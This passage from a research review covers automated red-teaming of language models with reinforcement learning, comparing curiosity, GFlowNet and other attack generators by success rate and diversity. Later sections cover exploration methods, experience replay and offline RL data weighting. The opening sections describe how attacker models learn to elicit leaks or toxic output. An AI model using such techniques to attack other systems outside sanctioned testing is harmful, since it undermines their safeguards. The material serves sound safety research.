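Some researchers have changed what the red-team model looks for. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI also rewarded attacks for differing from past attempts. Padmakumar and colleagues give their red-team model a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to leak data. A larger language model supplies specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a checklist of five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. On goals not included in the red-team model's training, attacks succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21% without training. Hong's workshop paper on robots that follow language instructions also extends red-teaming beyond toxic text, to failures in a robot's actions, which a toxicity classifier can't score.

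### How the methods did when others tested them

Zheng and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning methods on shared code, using GPT-2 as both the red-team model and the target, with three random seeds for each method. *DiveR-CT* did better than the curiosity method, and *CALM* did about as well as the methods that reward whole prompts. No method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of toxicity and variety. Collecting 256 test cases per update usually made training more stable than collecting 64 or 32.

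Their measure is an improvement in some ways. It excludes gibberish, and it scores the variety of every prompt against the complete record after training, whereas earlier studies scored novelty against a record that was still growing. But they also trained a new method on this variety score, so it's unsurprising that it beat both *DiveR-CT* and the curiosity method. It's also unclear how closely their version of Hong's method matches the original, because the formula they give for it includes only the reward for novel meaning.

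*Stable-GFlowNet* reports much worse results for the curiosity method. Kwon and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the red-team model and its chat version as the target. They drew 1,024 prompts from each method and grouped the successful ones by meaning to count how many were distinct. Most figures are averages of three trials. The table includes Jailbreak-R1, a larger red-team model that its developers had trained against eight other models. Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it.

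| Method | Distinct successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 21 | 2.5% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 3 | 91.7% |
| Curiosity | 4 | 36.8% |
| Older GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% |

The 66.1% figure for Rainbow Teaming is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists 38 successes in 1,024 attempts, or 3.7%.

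Four distinct attacks is a poor result for a method designed to produce variety. Part of the explanation may be that Kwon and colleagues counted only what the finished model wrote, whereas Hong and colleagues counted every test case written during training. A policy that keeps moving on from familiar prompts can produce a wide range of them over a whole run but only a narrow range at any one moment. The finished model also received the same request every time, while Hong and colleagues varied the seed text, which itself adds variety. The novelty weights could matter too, since Zhao and colleagues had found that the default ones did badly against targets that were harder to provoke.

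A developer who uses the curiosity method should keep the whole training record rather than rely on the final model to reproduce it. A GFlowNet is more convenient because its finished model is meant to produce varied output.

Kwon and colleagues also tested coverage in a way closer to what a developer needs. They trained the target to refuse one method's attacks, then attacked it with another's. After training on the older GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's did. They didn't train a target on the curiosity method's attacks, so its value for defence is untested here.

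Stable-GFlowNet's lead shrinks on a model it did not train against. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it found 90 distinct attacks, compared with 78 from prompting a model with examples.

### Narrowing in newer models

Hong and colleagues had demonstrated collapse with a small model from 2019, so it might have been a weakness of such models. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for collapse in a 14-billion-parameter red-team model that was rewarded only for successful attacks. After every two updates to the red-team model, the target was also trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

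Tava used an embedding model to measure how much the attacks for the same harmful request differed in meaning. After 24 updates, the three runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread, while the share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks had also grown longer, and the embedding model tends to place longer texts closer together. Among attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the spread remained.

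Training the target could have narrowed the attacks by blocking one kind after another. To check this, Tava (2026) left the target unchanged in one run of a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, and the attacks narrowed sooner. After 12 updates they had kept 50% of their spread, against 89% when the target was learning. After 24 updates both runs were a little above 50%. Training the target seems to delay the narrowing, perhaps because it keeps weakening the attack the red-team model uses most.

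Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks were, so a reward for success alone pushes the policy towards a narrower range of attacks. This agrees with Hong's diagnosis, though the follow-up had only one run for each condition.

A comparison of three-word sequences showed little of the narrowing, even though more than 80% of the attacks eventually began with the same four words. A novelty reward based only on wording might have missed most of it, which is a good reason to reward novelty of meaning as well. Tava kept the novelty reward at zero in all the experiments, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the narrowing.

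Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity reward to a modern model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with mixed results. In one setting, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on unfamiliar goals, but slightly less often on familiar ones. In the setting that had worked best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacks almost stopped working. Each result comes from a single run.

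Unlike Hong's reward, the one used by Padmakumar and colleagues compares each new attack with a fixed set that the untrained model wrote. This may matter because a policy that finds one attack unlike anything in the set can keep repeating it without losing reward. That would explain a loss of variety, but not why the attacks stopped working, which is more likely due to the balance between the rewards. The paper's appendix lists the reward for a successful attack as 0.2 in these runs, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best setting. If 0.2 is correct, the policy could gain as much from a modest drop in similarity as from a successful attack. The researchers weighted the two rewards equally and did not have the computing power to try other weights.

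## How to balance novelty with the task and learn from uneven data

Trouble balancing rewards probably disrupted Padmakumar and colleagues' training. Hong had met this problem years earlier in video games and simulated robots. Most of his work before the red-teaming paper is about how an agent should explore when the task reward is rare or misleading, and which past experience it should learn from.

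### Getting out of a rut

In HalfCheetah, a standard simulation, a robot earns reward for moving forward. Algorithms often learn to flip it onto its back and wriggle. This earns something, and small changes to the wriggle don't lead to running, so training stalls there. Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to dislodge such policies by making the agent act differently from its recent self. Their training minimises

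L_D = L − α · D(π, π′)

where L is the algorithm's usual loss, π is the current policy, π′ is a recent one and D is the distance between them. For most of their algorithms, D is the KL divergence between the actions that the two policies would choose in the same situation. Subtracting it from the loss means that a larger distance counts as an improvement.

After each update, the program multiplies the scale α by 1.01 if the average distance is at or below a threshold, and by 0.99 otherwise. If the policy stays too close to its past versions for 70 updates in a row, α roughly doubles, and so does the pressure on the policy to change.

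Hong and his co-authors added this term to several algorithms, including DQN, DeepMind's method for learning to play Atari games. They tested it on square grids where the agent starts in one corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, with no other rewards. DQN with the diversity term averaged 1.0 on grids 50, 100 and 200 squares wide, while standard DQN averaged 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. Adding random noise to the network's weights, another common way to encourage exploration, gave 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0.

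Hong and colleagues made the task much harder by scattering decoys, small rewards that ended the episode, across the middle of the grid. Their method's averages on the three grids fell to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.21, while the other two methods never averaged more than 0.01. The paper lists a decoy's value as 0.001, but the averages fit 0.01 much better. If the value was 0.01, the diversity term got the agent to the far corner in roughly 20%, 60% and 20% of episodes, so the agent still usually failed on two of the three grids.

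The method also produced a HalfCheetah that balanced and ran, and was the only one to learn a successful policy for the Atari game *Venture*. It did not improve results on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

A difficulty with this approach is that policies can choose different actions and still behave alike. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, illustrate this with three routes across a small grid, two that zigzag close to the diagonal and one that follows the edge. Most people would call the zigzags similar, but the KL divergence between them is infinite, as it is between a zigzag and the edge route. Another action-based measure puts the two zigzags four times as far apart as a zigzag and the edge route. In a football simulation, a player far from the ball can raise a team's diversity score by moving randomly in ways that don't affect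 play.

Fu and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between the situations the policies reach. By this measure, the edge route on the grid is about twice as far from a zigzag as the two zigzags are from each other. They wanted a set of distinct strategies, whereas Hong wanted one good policy, so some wasted variety matters less to him. But if an agent can satisfy the diversity term with pointless movements, it has less incentive to go anywhere new. The red-teaming method's reward for novel wording has a similar weakness.

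### Keeping curiosity from distracting the agent

A novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar situations avoids some of this trouble, because pointless movements earn little. One of the best-known versions is random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another network whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error is large for screens the agent has rarely seen, and this error is used as the novelty reward.

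RND helps greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* but makes the agent worse at *James Bond*, where the task reward is easier to find. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small maze. The goal was at the top, and objects in the bottom corridor changed place every episode, so they never became familiar. The agent with RND was drawn to the corridor and did worse than one without curiosity.

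The usual remedy is to tune the weight on novelty for each game. This is slow, and no single weight Chen and colleagues tried worked well across the games they examined. The best weight can also change during training, since an agent that has found the goal has less reason to keep looking around. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), instead maximises the sum of task and novelty reward on the condition that

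J_task(π_mixed) = max J_task(π_task)

J_task is the expected task reward. The left side is what the curious policy earns, and the right side is the most that any policy could earn by pursuing the task alone. Curiosity can then affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task, but it can't lower the task score.

Nobody knows the right side in advance, so EIPO trains a task-only policy alongside the mixed one and uses it as a stand-in. The mixed policy maximises

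(1 + α) · task reward + novelty reward

where α is a multiplier that starts at the same value in every game. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collected, so the task-only policy also benefits from places that curiosity led to. This works only while the two remain fairly similar, because an agent can't reliably judge its own policy from the experience of a very different one.

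Suppose an agent can take one route worth 1.0 in task reward and 0.2 in novelty, or a second worth 0.2 and 1.5. With α at 0, the totals are 1.2 and 1.7, so the mixed policy takes the second route. The task-only policy takes the first and earns 0.8 more task reward. This shortfall pushes α up, and once α passes 0.625, the mixed policy switches to the first route too. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a task-only policy finds almost no reward at first, so there is no shortfall and the agent remains free to explore.

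Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games, using at least five runs per game. Averaged across the games, a run of ordinary RND had a 0.49 probability of beating a run trained on the task reward alone on the same game, while a run of EIPO had a 0.65 probability. EIPO's gains were widespread, but this measure counts wins of any size, so it doesn't show how large they were.

Two comparisons suggest that the constraint matters. A method that kept the two policies similar without the constraint was no more consistent than RND with normalised task rewards. Steadily reducing the novelty reward worked better than leaving it fixed, but EIPO beat that schedule with probability 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which matches that schedule, but in *Carnival* it fell towards the end and the score rose sharply.

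EIPO's gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards an agent for outcomes it failed to predict. They kept the starting value and step size of α from the RND experiments. ICM may be a worse novelty reward, but EIPO may also need retuning for each kind of novelty reward, which would bring back some of the work it was meant to save.

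*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2024), which Hong co-authored, extends the idea to the hand-designed hints that his thesis discusses. Its method requires the policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained on the hints alone. The hint-trained policy's reward is easier to estimate than the best possible score.

The red-teaming paper suggests EIPO as a fix for its novelty weights, but EIPO may need changes to suit red-teaming. Novelty in a game is a means to a higher score, whereas a red team wants variety for its own sake. If a collapsed policy averages 0.9 for toxicity by repeating one prompt, a varied set of prompts averaging 0.6 violates EIPO's constraint, and α will rise until the variety is gone. A designer could instead require some fraction of the best toxicity score, though that fraction would be another number to choose.

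### Learning backwards from the goal

Finding a reward is only part of the problem, since the agent must then work out which earlier actions led to it. DQN does this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. Each update uses one recorded step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The new estimate depends on the estimate for the next situation, so an update is wasted if the agent hasn't yet learned anything about that situation.

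In a chain of ten steps, suppose there is a reward only at the end and every estimate starts at zero. If the program updates the steps from last to first, it reaches the start after 10 updates. If it draws steps at random, it needs an average of 10 draws to pick the last step, another 10 to pick the one before it, and so on, for an average total of 100. For a chain of 50 steps, the figures are 50 and 2,500.

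DQN normally draws its stored steps at random. *Topological Experience Replay* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead links them into a graph, with situations as points and recorded steps as arrows between them. The program starts at final states, such as a solved puzzle, and follows the arrows backwards, updating its value estimates as it goes. It converts each screen image into a short code to recognise situations it has seen before. The backward search can't reach recorded steps that have no path to a final state, so part of each batch comes from ordinary replay.

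The graph can link separate episodes, which gives it an advantage over replaying each episode in reverse. Suppose the agent goes through a doorway and reaches the goal in one episode, but goes through the same doorway and gets lost in another. Replaying the first episode in reverse teaches the agent nothing about the route it took to the doorway in the second. The graph joins the two routes at the doorway, so the value of the goal spreads back along both. When Hong and colleagues removed most other differences between the two methods, the graph still did better.

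In a chain test where every method learned from the same recorded experience, the graph method solved the task after 30 updates. Replaying single episodes in reverse took about twice as many on average, and random replay had not solved it after 100. The graph method also learned faster in Minigrid, a set of small mazes with doors and keys, and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where its lead grew with larger maps and more boxes. Giving the other methods up to eight times as many updates didn't consistently help, apparently because they began to overestimate values.

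The method depends on the task having a recognisable end. In four Atari games where the aim isn't to reach a final state, it did no better than ordinary replay. It also needs the agent to return to exactly the same situation. Hong and colleagues found that even small changes in an image produced very different codes, which doesn't matter in a grid world but would be a serious problem for a robot's camera. If no situation ever repeats, the graph splits into separate episodes and loses its main advantage.

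*Introspective Experience Replay* (Kumar and Nagaraj, 2022) needs neither a graph nor a final state. It finds the stored steps whose outcomes differed most from the agent's estimates and replays the steps just before them. It was the best of four replay methods in 11 of 13 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The main comparison leaves out the graph method, so it doesn't show which is better at mazes and puzzles. But Kumar and Nagaraj tested their method on a wider range of tasks, and it would be the more natural choice where goals are unclear.

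### Learning from mostly poor records

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action missing from the records has no way to find out. Most offline algorithms therefore maximise something like

J(π) − α · average of C(s, a)

where J(π) is the estimated return (total reward) of the policy and C(s, a) is a penalty for departing from the recorded action a in situation s. The average treats every record alike, so when most of them are poor, the penalty holds the policy to poor behaviour.

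In a dataset of 100 recorded attempts, or trajectories, of equal length, 95 might have a return of 1 and five a return of 10. The average return is 1.45, and an algorithm that stays close to the data will get about the same. If it instead samples each trajectory in proportion to its return, the five good ones make up about a third of the samples, and the average rises to 4.1 without new data.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, use a steeper rule. They rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1 and give trajectory i a weight of

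w_i ∝ exp(G_i / T)

where G_i is its rescaled return and T controls how strongly the rule favours the best. With T at 0.2, one of the two values they used, the average in the example becomes 9.0. At 0.1, the other value, it is 9.99, and the 95 poor trajectories hardly count.

Such a steep rule can favor lucky outcomes over better actions. Hong and colleagues give the example of one action that always returns 0.6 and another that returns 1 or 0 on a coin flip. A program that keeps only returns above 0.8 learns from the winning flips alone, so it chooses the coin flip, which yields 0.5 on average. Their theory therefore assumes that actions have predictable results. To correct for luck in the starting position, they offer a variant called advantage weighting, which subtracts the return expected from that position.

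They tested the weights on simulated robots by mixing a few trajectories from an expert policy into many random ones. Scores were scaled so that 0 matched random behaviour and 1 matched the expert. With 5% expert trajectories, plain imitation scored 0.04 on data from a one-legged hopping robot, and advantage weighting raised this to 0.97. Keeping only the best tenth of the trajectories gave 0.05. For HalfCheetah, the weights raised the score only from 0.02 to 0.14, though it reached 0.68 when 10% of the data was expert. On 30 ordinary datasets with plenty of good trajectories, the weights made little difference overall.

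*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023) also reports that a standard offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), performed much worse as successful trajectories became rarer in a maze dataset. It warns that resampling can do harm by changing which policy the data appears to come from. The warning is about sampling by the size of the agent's prediction errors, which has no tendency to favour good behaviour, whereas Hong's weights are meant to shift the apparent policy towards a better one.

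Weighting whole trajectories has a limit of its own, since a poor attempt can contain a good stretch. It also needs complete trajectories, and many real records are fragments. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, give each recorded step its own weight, w(s, a), and train a network to choose the weights by maximising

average of [w(s, a) · r(s, a) − λ_F (w(s′) − w(s, a))²] − λ_K · KL

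The first term favours steps that earn reward. Alone, it would put all the weight on the final step, and the policy would not learn how to reach it. The λ_F term prevents this by requiring the weight on a situation to match the weight on the step leading into it, so the steps that lead to a reward also gain weight. The KL term keeps the weight from concentrating on a few rare steps.

In a small test with four connected rooms, Hong and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories, none of which took the best route. Weighting individual steps recovered that route by joining good stretches from different trajectories, which weighting whole trajectories couldn't do.

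They then compared the methods on 72 imbalanced datasets. Here are four of the CQL results, each from a dataset of 5% expert and 95% random data, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert performance. The fragments were 10 to 50 steps long and started from many different positions.

| Robot and records | Equal weights | Trajectory weights | Step weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, whole trajectories | 16 | 100 | about 59 | 107 |
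| Walker, whole trajectories | 0 | 108 | about 21 | 108 |
| Hopper, fragments | 5 | 10 | about 37 | 60 |
| Ant, fragments | 13 | 29 | about 66 | 102 |

With whole trajectories, trajectory weights provide nearly all of the improvement, and step weights alone are clearly worse. Trajectory weights lose most of their value with fragments, where a high return may only mean that the recording began in a good position. Step weights help there, and combining the two is best or tied for best in all four rows.

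Combining both kinds of weighting can also hurt performance when the data is already good. On a dataset of only expert HalfCheetah trajectories, CQL scored 81 with equal weights and 22 with the combination. Hong and colleagues describe the methods as on par with equal weights on ordinary datasets, which is fair on average but doesn't reflect this case. They have no theoretical guarantee that reweighting helps, and each result comes from only three runs.

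Reweighting also can't make up for a real shortage of good examples. When they cut the datasets to a twentieth of their size, no method beat random behaviour with 1% or 5% good data, so they reported results only for datasets with 10%. The new terms need tuning too. On one Hopper dataset, raising λ_K from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the CQL score from 55 to 4.
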